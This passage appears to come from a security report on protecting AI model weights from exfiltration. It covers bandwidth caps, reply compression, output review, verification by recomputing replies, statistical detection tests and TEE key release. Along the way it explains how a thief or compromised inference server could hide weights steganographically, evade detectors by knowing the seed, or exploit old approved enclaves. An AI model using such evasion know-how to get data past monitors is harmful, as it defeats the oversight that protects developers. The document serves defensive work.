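Calculating the cap from the number of weights is therefore safer than calculating it from the file size. A trillion weights at about one bit each take up 125 GB, whether the company stores them in 2 TB or has already compressed them to 500 GB. To make the theft last at least *D* days, the cap must be no higher than 125/*D* GB a day. RAND suggests limiting a research environment's output to 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which is 20 GB for the example model. Under that limit, the theft would take about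 seven years at 1.15 bits per weight, but only one year with 100-fold compression.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal. Extra training to make them less compressible increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent. Another defense regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers got around it for a single layer by calculating quantities that the transformation doesn't change, although reconstructing a whole model seemed much harder. They considered watermarks the most promising defense. Marking a layer with the time and place of its storage took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training. They didn't test it against deliberate removal, and a watermark only helps a company trace a theft after it happens.

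### Compressing replies so that the cap can be lower

The company can use compression too. If its legitimate traffic shrinks, it can lower the cap by the same proportion. Greenblatt proposed doing this with two data centers. The inner one holds the model that needs protection, and the outer one communicates with users and holds a weaker model that the company can afford to lose. An answer then travels as follows:

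1. The outer data center gives the user's request a number and passes it inward.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The inner data center compresses the answer with its own copy of the weak model and sends it, with the request's number, over the capped link.
4. The outer data center uses its weak model to restore the exact answer and sends it to the user.

The compression in step 3 is called arithmetic coding. A token to which the weak model gave probability *p* takes up about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 90 percent takes up about 0.15 bits, while one with a probability of one in a thousand takes up about 10. Most of the space therefore goes to the parts of the answer that the weak model predicted poorly. Greenblatt thought an average of 0.1 bits per token was plausible in an optimistic case.

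Rinberg and colleagues measured how well this works on real conversations between users and chatbots. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the answers compressed to 18 percent of their original size. LoRA adapters, small add-ons trained on particular topics, reduced this to 9 percent when the researchers picked the right adapter, and 10 percent when software picked one based on the user's prompt. An uncompressed token takes about 15 bits by their measure, so 9 percent is roughly 1.4 bits per token. That is much smaller than the original, but still more than ten times Greenblatt's optimistic figure.

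In the example cluster, it would shrink the replies from 6 GB a day to 0.6 GB. Logs would then make up most of the remaining 2.1 GB, so the company would also have to keep detailed logs inside the boundary and send out only summaries. If the summaries took 0.15 GB, the total would be 0.75 GB, and the cap could fall from 10 GB to 1 GB a day. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculates that 2 TB would take 2,000 days to leave at that rate, but notes that compression would shorten this. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, the example model would take 144 days. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success would fall from 87 percent under the old cap to 24 percent under the new one.

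The company can compress answers further if users don't need the exact wording. When Rinberg and colleagues asked the strong model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the compressed answers shrank from about 7 percent of their original size to just under 4 percent. They found that favoring compressible answers did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but they did not test whether the answers became harder to follow.

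In the paper's most extreme method, which resembles the game Twenty Questions, a small model attempts a problem, asks a strong model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and uses the answers to revise it. Only the ten answers have to cross the capped link, because the inner data center can run the same small model to generate the same questions. In the tests, Claude Haiku was the small model and Claude Opus the strong one. Of the problems that Opus could solve but Haiku had first failed, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent after revision on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

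Much of this improvement came from asking questions rather than from Opus's answers. On a set of programming tasks, Haiku solved 36.4 percent of such problems when it answered its own questions and 37.9 percent when Opus answered them. On competition mathematics, Haiku did better without Opus. Opus could also see the correct solutions while answering, which it couldn't in real use. Sending ten bits is therefore not yet a realistic substitute for sending an answer, though the method might improve.

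Even the exact method in the numbered list works only if both copies of the weak model calculate identical probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of an answer undecodable. Greenblatt notes that sending an answer piece by piece, so that users don't have to wait, adds labels and other overhead to every message. A batch of 128 answers with ten tokens each might contain only about 100 bits of text at the optimistic rate, so the company would probably need its own network protocol to keep the overhead small.

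### The dispute over rate limits

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about the value of rate limits, and later work offers support for both sides.

Greenblatt argues for caps on the grounds that a company's best model may never generate much more data than its weights contain. Under a common rule for training efficiently, a model has about one weight for every 20 tokens of training text. If users were going to request vastly more tokens over the model's lifetime than it was trained on, the company would have done better to spend more on training. Also, most of the tokens a model handles are in prompts, which don't have to leave. Caps are also simple, so engineers can check a device that counts bytes much more thoroughly than they can check an inference server with hundreds of libraries.

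The argument against caps is that the largest services send out too much data. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) about their compression research, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB. A cap just above that traffic would delay a theft by about a day, even without compression. A commenter on the post, working partly from Google's published figures, suggested 1 to 10 TB of output per data center per day and 1 to 10 TB for a model. Agents add to the traffic. The post estimates that a team using coding agents accounts for 0.7 GB a day, as much as 23,000 of the users in the example.

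These traffic estimates are rough, and they combine the output of many models. Much of that output probably comes from smaller models, which generate far more tokens per weight. Greenblatt's argument applies only to a company's best model, and he accepts that caps may protect weaker models less well or at greater cost. But if a company's best model is also its most popular product, his argument looks too optimistic.

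How long a cap can delay theft therefore depends on the ratio of a model's necessary daily output to the size of its compressed weights, which differs between uses of the same model. In the example, 7.5 GB of daily traffic is about a twentieth of the 144 GB that a thief has to move, so a cap delays the theft by weeks. For a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, daily output may be similar to the size of the weights, and a cap might delay theft by only hours. For an unreleased model that a few hundred researchers use inside the boundary, very little data has to leave, and a cap could delay theft by years.

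Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that caps could cheaply stop attackers from taking the weights unless they breached the building's physical security, and a 60 percent chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defense. He said that he wasn't a security expert and that the answer depended on figures that only AI companies have.

### Caps at Anthropic and in the SL5 draft

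In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced limits on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave its systems. It described the limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other new protections. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a possible theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It also saw the limits as preparation for possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection.

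In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed the controls first among its notable protections for weights. It said they make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than its 2025 goal. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The protections are meant to defend against criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers. The report says defending against nation-states with novel attacks, and against insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights, would require more than Anthropic has achieved.

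Staff from several developers have also contributed to the draft SL5 standard, which makes a hardware cap one of its main protections. The draft's acknowledgments list the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, with a note that being named doesn't imply endorsement.

Control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which Thiergart and colleagues adapted from NIST's catalog, requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Weight enclaves would hold the systems that use the weights directly, and would be isolated parts of a larger network that itself has no outside connections. The limit is meant to keep the weights safe even if nobody notices an attempt to steal them. Monitoring and regular exfiltration tests would supplement the limit but not replace it.

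The draft's main assumption is that the protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If they are not, the company needs other controls. To keep outputs small, the draft suggests placing systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, and combining results. A model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

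The draft doesn't set a number for the cap. Each company chooses its own based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. At SL5, those attackers may spend years on an operation. For copying out the example model at 1.15 bits per weight to take two years, the cap would have to be about 0.2 GB a day, or around 18 kilobits per second. That allows more than 30 million words a day, which should be plenty for a research group that reads results and plans, but not for a public service.

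### Legitimate outputs as large as the weights

A cap can't separate theft from legitimate work that also has to send out the weights, such as saving a training checkpoint. If each of the example model's checkpoints is assumed to be 14 TB, including the optimizer's state, sending one across a boundary with a cap of 10 GB a day would take almost four years. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because the training program repeatedly sends updated weights to the servers that generate new answers. The checkpoint storage and those servers must therefore be inside the boundary with the training run.

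Copying a finished model to another site is harder to arrange because the data has to leave the first site. Exempting this traffic from the data limit is dangerous. If the fine-tuning job is allowed to send 2 TB to a second data center at any time, an attacker in that job has an uncapped link and only needs to redirect the data or compromise a machine at the other end.

A company can reduce this risk by giving the task to a separate program that sends only files two people have approved. The program would check each file's hash before sending it and encrypt the file so that only the intended site could read it. The reader jobs would have no access to the link. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by prohibiting direct network links between weight enclaves and requiring any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted physical disks.

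Disks are practical for moving a new model every few months, but not for a training run spread across several sites, which may need to exchange updates as large as the weights many times a day. The draft says such training might be infeasible under this rule and lists the question as unresolved. One speculative idea is for the sites to exchange updates by disk once a day. A company may have to choose between training across sites and keeping a strict cap on outgoing data.

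### Copies inside the cluster and smaller secrets

If the company caps only the data leaving the building, transfers within the cluster don't count toward the cap. An attacker could copy the 2 TB file from a reader to the plotting job's node in under half an hour without sending anything through the internet gateway. That node has weaker protection and may have an exit that the company forgot to cap, such as a backup service. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend also limiting transfers between internal systems. In the example cluster, the tightest cap should be around the nodes that run readers, with a second one at the edge of the building.

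A cap on outgoing data protects smaller models much less. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, it takes up little more than 1 GB, which a thief could send out in about three hours under a cap of 10 GB a day. Some companies run a public model with private LoRA adapters, which contain everything they want to keep secret. An adapter may be only 10 to 200 MB. Rinberg and colleagues estimate in their post that a thief could send one out in 20 minutes to 8 hours, even if the cap allowed only the 0.7 GB a day that a small team needs.

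Training methods are smaller still. At 10 GB a day, a 1 MB description of a new algorithm takes less than nine seconds to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 should protect research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model, as well as the weights. Any cap that lets researchers read their own results would also let such a description out, so protecting it depends on who can read it and what the company checks before data leaves.

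## Checking the data that leaves

In output review, software or a person checks the content of data before it leaves. A cap limits only volume, so the example cluster's gateway, with its cap of 10 GB a day, lets 3 KB of stolen weights through as readily as a 3 KB answer. With review in place, a thief has to hide the weights inside data that looks legitimate, so only part of each message can carry them. If that part is a tenth, the thief can get 1 GB of weights out a day instead of 10 GB.

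The better a checker can predict the output, the smaller the part of it that can carry a secret. If the checker can predict a message exactly, that message can't carry a secret, because the checker would detect any change.

### Matching the check to the output

| Output | What a checker can predict | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Model replies | Nearly every token, given the right records | Recomputation on a trusted machine |
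| Metrics and logs | The fields and the range of each value | A fixed format |
| Evaluation reports | The usual size, and the scores | A size norm, plus recomputing some scores |
| Exported files | Often very little | Approval by two people after a delay |

At SL4, RAND wants every communication with the outside to fit one of a small set of well-understood uses, with an alert for anything else. Job identity helps because the gateway can choose which check to apply based on the sender's SPIFFE ID. The fine-tuning job could then be limited to sending metrics in one format.

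Suppose that job reports 20 numbers a minute, each rounded to three significant digits. Each number carries about 10 bits, so the reports carry at most 36 KB a day, and sending out a 125 GB compressed copy of the weights this way would take more than 9,000 years. Logs are harder to check because they contain free text and random-looking identifiers. The gateway can replace error messages with codes from a fixed list and assign the identifiers itself, while the full logs stay inside.

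Comparing an evaluation report's size with the usual size catches crude abuse. If a report is normally 200 KB, the gateway can hold one of 50 MB until somebody explains it. A separate job can also check some of the scores by recomputing them from the model's stored answers. A person still has to read the written commentary.

Exported files, such as a trained adapter or a compiled program, are the hardest to check by eye, since nobody can spot stolen weights in a list of numbers. If an approved recipe produces the file, a second machine can rebuild it and compare the hashes. Otherwise the approvers can only judge whether anyone needs the export and whether its size makes sense. At SL5, RAND wants several people to review anything that leaves the isolated network, and wants the total limited to 50 GB a month. A 125 GB copy of the weights could leave within that limit in two and a half months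 if the reviewers noticed nothing.

### Why filtering the text is not enough

Replies to users make up 6 GB of the example cluster's 7.5 GB of normal daily traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters for these replies that need little compute. One checks for odd patterns such as long strings of digits. The other measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. Both would stop a server that pasted weights straight into its replies.

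Neither works well against steganography, which hides data inside normal-looking messages, for example in the choice between two equally natural words. The paper restates a 2002 theorem that, if basic cryptography works at all, some hiding scheme will get past any efficient filter almost as often as text with no hidden data does.

Such a scheme can still carry only a limited amount of data, because a message can't hide more data than it has unpredictability. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed chatbot answers to about 9 percent of their size, so perfectly disguised data could make up roughly a tenth of the traffic.

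Most of that unpredictability comes from the random numbers the inference server uses to choose words. A checker with the same random numbers can predict the reply far better.

### Recomputing a reply

In a common method called Gumbel-Max sampling, the server adds a random number to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a computer can generate the same sequence again. The scheme of Rinberg and colleagues uses this as follows:

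1. A gateway between the inference server and the users logs each prompt, reply and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate machine, the verifier, picks some of the logged replies at random.
3. The verifier runs each prompt and reply through its own trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in one pass.
4. It adds the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the server should have picked at each position.
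5. The security team investigates if the differences are larger than honest machines would produce.

The verifier always continues from the reply the server sent. If it wrote its own reply instead, one changed word would alter everything after it and make the rest of the comparison useless. Processing a finished text is also 3 to 10 times faster than generating one.

### Why honest machines disagree

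Suppose the inference server computes totals of 5.31 for "big" and 5.30 for "large", so it outputs "big". If the verifier's arithmetic gives 5.31 for "big" but 5.32 for "large", the verifier gets "large", and the server wrongly appears to have changed a word.

Such differences arise because processors round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server handles together. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing only the number of requests altered 0.3 to 0.6 percent of tokens in two Llama models. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parts of the network, and a small difference can grow if it changes which parts are used.

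Even so, replies are highly repeatable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion study on checking outside AI providers, found that over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The rest typically had only two or three plausible alternatives.

A company can remove much of the variation by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Karvonen and colleagues note that this works when the model, software and chip all stay the same, but large services often mix several kinds of chip. A thief can hide data in the remaining variation, because a deliberate change can look like a rounding difference.

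### How much room the thief has left

Rinberg and colleagues limit how much data a thief could hide in the model's output, without assuming how the thief would encode it. For each token, the verifier estimates the probability that an honest server with the same seed would have produced it, and counts the token as admissible if that probability is above a chosen threshold. If *A* tokens are admissible at some position, the server's choice there can carry at most log₂ *A* bits, which is zero for one admissible token and one bit for two.

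If a 500-token reply has one admissible token at 490 positions and two at the other ten, it can hide at most 10 bits. Without any check, 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 8,300 bits.

The probability estimates are imperfect. In tests on one Qwen model, about 0.1 percent of honest tokens got the worst possible score. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the token's rank in the model's scores before the random numbers are applied. The paper calls a token "suspicious" if it has a low probability but a high rank, and "dangerous" if both are low. If the rank cutoff is eight, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

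The researchers tested this on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, which slows theft by a factor of at least 200. Longer prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly. The bound favors the thief because it assumes an outside accomplice who has the seed and knows the model's exact probabilities.

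The paper gives inconsistent rates for false positives, the honest tokens that its method wrongly labels dangerous. The abstract puts the rate below 1 percent, and the list of contributions puts it at 0.01 percent. If errors were independent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token replies would contain a false positive at a rate of 0.01 percent, and more than 99 percent would at a rate of 1 percent.

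### What checking costs

The verifier can detect a large theft by checking a random sample of replies. If 1 percent of replies carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of these replies, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The example cluster sends about 2 million replies a day, so the larger sample is 0.6 percent of a day's replies. Because checking is faster than generating, checking that sample would add roughly 0.2 percent or less to the computing bill.

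Sampling detects a theft only after some data has left. Suppose a thief fills whole replies with weights and the verifier checks one reply in 10,000. By the time it has checked ten of the thief's replies, about 300 MB has left, or 0.24 percent of the compressed copy. To prevent that loss, the gateway could hold every reply until it passes the check, but this would add 10 to 33 percent to the computing needed and make users wait.

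The scheme also depends on parts of the cluster that the thief must not control. The gateway must accurately log what leaves, in records that nobody can edit. The inference server must be unable to predict which replies the verifier will pick. A trusted system must supply the seeds, because an inference server that chose its own could hide data in the choice. Some servers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Certain versions accept any draft that is likely enough, which leaves more room for hidden data.

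The same check also finds accidental faults. Karvonen and colleagues report that a bug at Anthropic degraded replies for weeks before anyone noticed, and that their method can detect a model running at reduced precision within 300 tokens. A company therefore has a reason to run a verifier even if nobody ever tries to steal its weights, though its security team will have to distinguish bugs from attacks.

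### A follow-up test and its criticism

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows how much the choice of method matters. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both studies.

The new study used four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B from the earlier one. Between 41 and 87 percent of honest replies contained at least one mismatched token, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. The researchers then used the 2025 classification to build the simplest possible alarm, which goes off at the first dangerous token. It went off on nearly all honest sequences of 250 replies. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, because the altered tokens all ranked high enough to be classed as suspicious rather than dangerous.

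A run of 250 replies contains tens of thousands of tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent per token would produce several false alarms. This is a problem with one way of using the 2025 method, and it doesn't undermine the bound on hidden data.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose measuring the gap between the two words' totals at each mismatch. In the "big" and "large" example, the gap was 0.01, so rounding easily explains the mismatch. A mismatch with a wide gap is much harder to explain that way. On honest traffic, 10 to 40 percent of tokens mismatched where the gap was smallest, and fewer than 0.1 percent where it was widest.

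Their test keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. Suppose 5 percent of honest replies contain a mismatch with a wide gap. The test might multiply the score by 4.8 after each such reply and by 0.8 after every other reply. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If an attack raises the share of these mismatches to 50 percent, the score nearly quadruples every two replies. The researchers average seven such scores, each for a different width of gap, and raise an alarm if the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 percent, however long the test runs.

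The test always caught a thief who lacked the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can limit changes to tokens whose top candidates have nearly equal scores. Against this thief, the test always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 replies on Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token, because honest mismatches with wide score gaps were more common in that model.

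The example cluster sends about 1.3 billion tokens a day. At an undetected leak of 0.030 bits per token, the thief would get about 5 MB a day and need 67 years to get the 125 GB copy, even if every reply carried hidden data. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about thirteen replies of 500 words.

The 1 percent guarantee holds only while traffic resembles the sample of honest replies used to set the rates, and that sample had 125 replies per model. A new kind of user or a software update may require a new sample. The largest model in either study has 32 billion weights, so it is uncertain how repeatable a frontier model's replies would be.

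### Matching each reply to a request

Rinberg and colleagues also recommend a one-in, one-out rule, under which the gateway releases a message from the inference server only if the message answers an incoming request. A compromised server then can't start sending data on its own. Someone outside has to request every piece through an account that the company can limit, investigate or close.

With this rule, a thief can't use the 2.5 GB a day between the example cluster's normal traffic and its cap unless the thief's accounts request that much. A thief who controlled 0.2 percent of accounts, which Brown and colleagues took as the upper limit, would have 400 accounts that together receive 12 MB a day at normal usage. Even if the thief could use every byte, extracting 125 GB would take 28 years. The thief could shorten this by requesting much more than usual, so the company also needs limits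 per account and some proof of who the customers are. The gateway should also limit the length of replies, because otherwise one short request could return a huge file.

### RAND's delay and output reconstruction

RAND's SL4 list includes "time-buffered review", which delays changes to the code of the interface to the weights, not outgoing data. At least 24 hours must pass between proposing a change and approving it, so that several people can see it and block it. Otherwise an attacker who had taken over a few employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight, much as the LiteLLM attackers approved their own release.

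The delay indirectly protects output review, because a thief who can edit the gateway's checks doesn't need to evade them. A company could also delay file exports by a day, so that colleagues have time to question a request nobody remembers making.

In output reconstruction, also at SL4, a program randomly modifies each answer after the model produces it, in ways that should hardly affect legitimate users. RAND suggests adding a little noise to the probabilities that some interfaces return, or passing the output through an independent autoencoder, a network that compresses data and rebuilds it. RAND lists output reconstruction among its defenses against callers who try to learn about a model from its answers, and warns that such AI-specific measures are less reliable than most of its other measures. The same noise would also scramble data that a compromised server had hidden in the fine detail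 of an answer.

This works better on images and sound than on text, because small changes to images and sound are hard to notice, while a changed word can break a program or alter a dose. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies the idea to the text, images and audio that AI agents send out. It measures success by how much hidden data can still get through when test programs try to send some, which is more informative than counting blocked messages.

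Reconstruction can also interfere with recomputation, because a rewritten reply no longer matches the one the verifier computes. To use both, the gateway would have to log the original reply before it is rewritten, and the rewriting would have to happen outside the inference server, beyond the thief's control.

### Combining review with a cap

A cap limits the volume of traffic, and review limits the share of it that can carry hidden data, so their effects multiply in Brown and colleagues' formula. The table assumes a 125 GB compressed copy, 10 GB of outputs a day, and a thief who receives all of them.

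| Share that can hide data | Time to send 125 GB | Thief's success at 1% daily detection | At 0.1% daily detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 12.5 days | 88% | 99% |
| 10% (assumed, for fluent text) | 125 days | 28% | 88% |
| 0.5% (recomputed replies) | 2,500 days | Almost zero | 8% |

Recomputation slows the theft 20-fold here, compared with 200-fold in the paper. The paper's baseline is a server that can send any tokens, including gibberish, which a simple filter would already catch.

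The last row also assumes that the company checks all 10 GB equally well. Suppose it recomputes the 6 GB of replies but lets a tenth of the 1.5 GB of logs carry hidden data. The replies then leak 0.03 GB a day and the logs 0.15 GB, and the theft takes 694 days instead of 2,500. If the company cuts the logs to 0.15 GB of summaries, the time rises to nearly 2,800 days, even if it checks the summaries no better than it checked the logs.

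The benefits of the two controls don't multiply if the company lowers the cap by compressing its replies. The same number of tokens still leaves each day, and each can hide as much data as before. Compression still helps against a thief who uses other routes, because the lower cap leaves less spare capacity.

### Timing, people and research results

Recomputation checks which tokens the server sent but not when it sent them. A checked token can hide about 0.08 bits, or 0.5 percent of the maximum. If a server could signal one bit per token by sending it early or late, the timing would carry about twelve times as much as the text. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief has no such covert channel, and they recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding their length. The gateway has to control the pace and padding because the inference server may be compromised. A steady pace means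 waiting for the slowest tokens, so users get their replies more slowly. At SL5, RAND requires random delays and computing time that does not depend on the values of the weights.

The verifier needs the weights, so a company that had cut its reader jobs from twelve to three would now have four. The company can protect the verifier much better than an inference server, because it can run slowly on simple code and needs to send out only a verdict on each reply. At one bit per verdict and 12,460 checks a day, leaking the compressed copy would take more than 200,000 years. The verifier should have its own identity and base image, or one poisoned library could compromise both it and the server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having separate teams run several verifiers, or using a version of the code from before a suspected break-in.

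Cryptographic proofs could let a verifier work without the weights, but producing them still takes far too long for a live service. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), an ordinary processor checked a sampled proof for a 70-billion-weight Llama model in 46 seconds without holding the weights. Running the model in the required form and producing the proof took about 13.9 hours for one inference.

Human reviewers can become less careful without anyone noticing. Someone who approves 50 exports a day and never sees a malicious one may soon stop looking closely. A company can measure this by planting harmless test files that reviewers ought to reject. Two reviewers who each catch 60 percent of these files will together catch 84 percent if they work independently, but only 60 percent if the second trusts the first.

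Research results are the hardest to review. Recomputing one might mean repeating a training run that took weeks, and rounding differences could still change the result. Results from a new experiment also have no usual size or format to compare them against. The company can keep bulky results inside, export short summaries and have someone who understands the work read them. That reader may notice 2 GB of unexplained numbers, but probably not a few hundred bits hidden in the last digits of a table.

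## Releasing decryption keys only to verified code

Caps and output review deal with code that can already read the weights. A company can also try to make the weights readable only inside programs it has checked. It encrypts the weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose hardware has signed a record of the program it is running.

SPIRE can tie a job's identity to the hash of its container image, but an attacker with root on the node can falsify that hash. Key release instead relies on two hardware features: a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read, and attestation, which is the hardware's signed record of what the TEE has loaded.

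### How the key reaches the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for inference. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, since renamed Irregular. For the example cluster's public inference server, the design would work as follows:

1. Engineers build the server program and compute its measurements, which are hashes of the program, the operating system beneath it and the startup process. They add these to the key service's approved list.
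2. They encrypt the 2 TB file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key that never leaves the key service. The encrypted file and the encrypted data key go into ordinary storage.
3. A node starts the program inside a TEE, and the hardware measures what it loads.
4. The program generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests an attestation document. The document contains the measurements and the public key, and the hardware signs it.
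5. The program sends the document and the encrypted data key to the key service.
6. The key service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with its list. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the program's public key and sends it back.
7. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

All messages between the TEE and the key service pass through the node's ordinary operating system, which the design assumes an attacker controls. Including the public key in step 4 makes this safe, because anyone who copies the attestation document and presents it to the key service gets back a data key that only the original TEE can decrypt.

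Encrypting the weights creates a much smaller secret, however. The data key is typically only 32 bytes, so an egress cap does nothing to delay its theft. If an attacker has already copied the encrypted file, a compromised inference server only has to leak the key, which it could hide in a few replies even under output review. A thief could also store the encrypted file for years and wait for someone to leak the key or break the cipher. It is therefore safer to keep the encrypted file behind the same egress limit as the readable weights, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a company can keep it in less secure storage because nobody can read it without the key.

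The weights are also too large to encrypt as a single message with AES-GCM, a common cipher that can safely encrypt at most about 69 GB per message. Engineers therefore have to split the 2 TB file into at least 30 pieces and give each one a different starting value.

### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
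|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | It may already support attestation checks | Someone who steals the company's administrator account can change the policy and decrypt the weights |
| A machine that the company controls | A stolen cloud account is not enough | The company has to build the service, protect its keys and check attestation documents correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a restart could lose the key |

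At SL4 and above, RAND calls for isolating the key inside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret this to mean the last option in practice.

Anyone who can edit the approved list can add a program that outputs the weights, so the people and services with that permission belong in the inventory of readers, alongside the accounts that can launch a reader job. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. This would suit a research model that restarts once a week better than a public service with 300 copies, some of which are probably restarting at any given time.

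### Extending the protection to accelerators

The steps so far bring the weights only into the CPU's memory. Large models run on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to accelerators.

The stronger way uses an accelerator with its own TEE. The TEE turns off debugging and performance counters during computation and encrypts the results before they leave the accelerator. The key service can check the accelerator's attestation and send it the key directly, so the CPU only forwards encrypted data. Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU can decrypt the weights and encrypt them again for the accelerator, but then a serious flaw in either TEE exposes the weights.

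The fallback is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the CPU's TEE. The hardware can let only the TEE's processor cores access the accelerator, or the company can treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because the weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. It may also be open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. A TEE that covers a whole virtual machine includes an operating system and its services, so an attacker has more code to search for bugs.

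The design treats the accelerator as one device and leaves the links between accelerators out of scope. The example model would depend on those links, because its weights would need at least eleven accelerators, assuming 192 GB of memory each.

### What key release adds to job identity

| Attacker | Job identity alone | With key release |
|---|---|---|
| Has root on a node that runs a reader | Reads the weights from memory | Finds only encrypted data |
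| Operates the machines for the company | Can copy the weights from memory | Finds only encrypted data, unless able to change the approved list |
| Runs a different program under a reader's identity | Gets the weights | Gets the encrypted file but no key |
| Controls the SPIRE server | Invents a reader and gets the weights | Gets the encrypted file but no key |
| Controls code inside an approved reader | Gets the weights | Gets the weights |

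Breaking into a reader, which would take an attacker an estimated 60 days of effort, is the only route in the earlier estimates that still leads directly to readable weights.

A company that already requires approval for launches and gives readers their own nodes would therefore gain nothing on this measure, because breaking into a reader was already the easiest route, but it would gain a second line of defense if one of those controls failed. Key release also creates new targets: the approved list, the system that builds the approved program, and the TEE hardware.

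These benefits apply only to copies of the weights that are never readable outside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and warn that an insecure backup could defeat it. Training normally takes place outside a TEE and leaves a readable copy of the model, so they suggest either destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted version is ready or training inside a TEE as well.

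### Approved programs that leak

Like an image hash, attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe. If engineers had built the inference server with the poisoned LiteLLM release and approved that build, the key service would have given the malware the key.

The measurements also stay the same if an attacker takes over the program after startup. The TEE would then help hide the attacker, because monitoring tools elsewhere on the node can't inspect it.

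Code in a TEE must also be secure against its own host. It may need to look up network addresses, open encrypted connections and contact the key service, all through an operating system that an attacker may control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the attacker could pose as one of the servers the code contacts and send replies designed to exploit a bug in the program that reads them.

If the old version stays on the approved list after such a bug is fixed, an attacker who controls a node can start that version, let it pass attestation and then exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). Companies often keep the previous release ready in case the new one fails, but every old version on the list gives an attacker another set of bugs to try.

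Attackers can also target the build system, because whoever controls it can put a backdoor into a program whose source code looks clean. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about how tools for building TEE programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with malware. A company can reduce this risk with reproducible builds, in which two teams compile the same source code separately and compare the results. A difference would expose tampering on one side, but identical results would not rule out a backdoor in the source code or in a compiler that both teams use.

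### Why RAND wants the code audited

RAND therefore sets conditions for the code as well as the hardware. At SL4, the code inside the TEE must be prespecified, audited and signed. Prespecifying the code gives the key service a fixed reference for comparing measurements, and the signature shows that the code on the machine is the code the auditors approved, but only the audit addresses whether that code leaks the weights.

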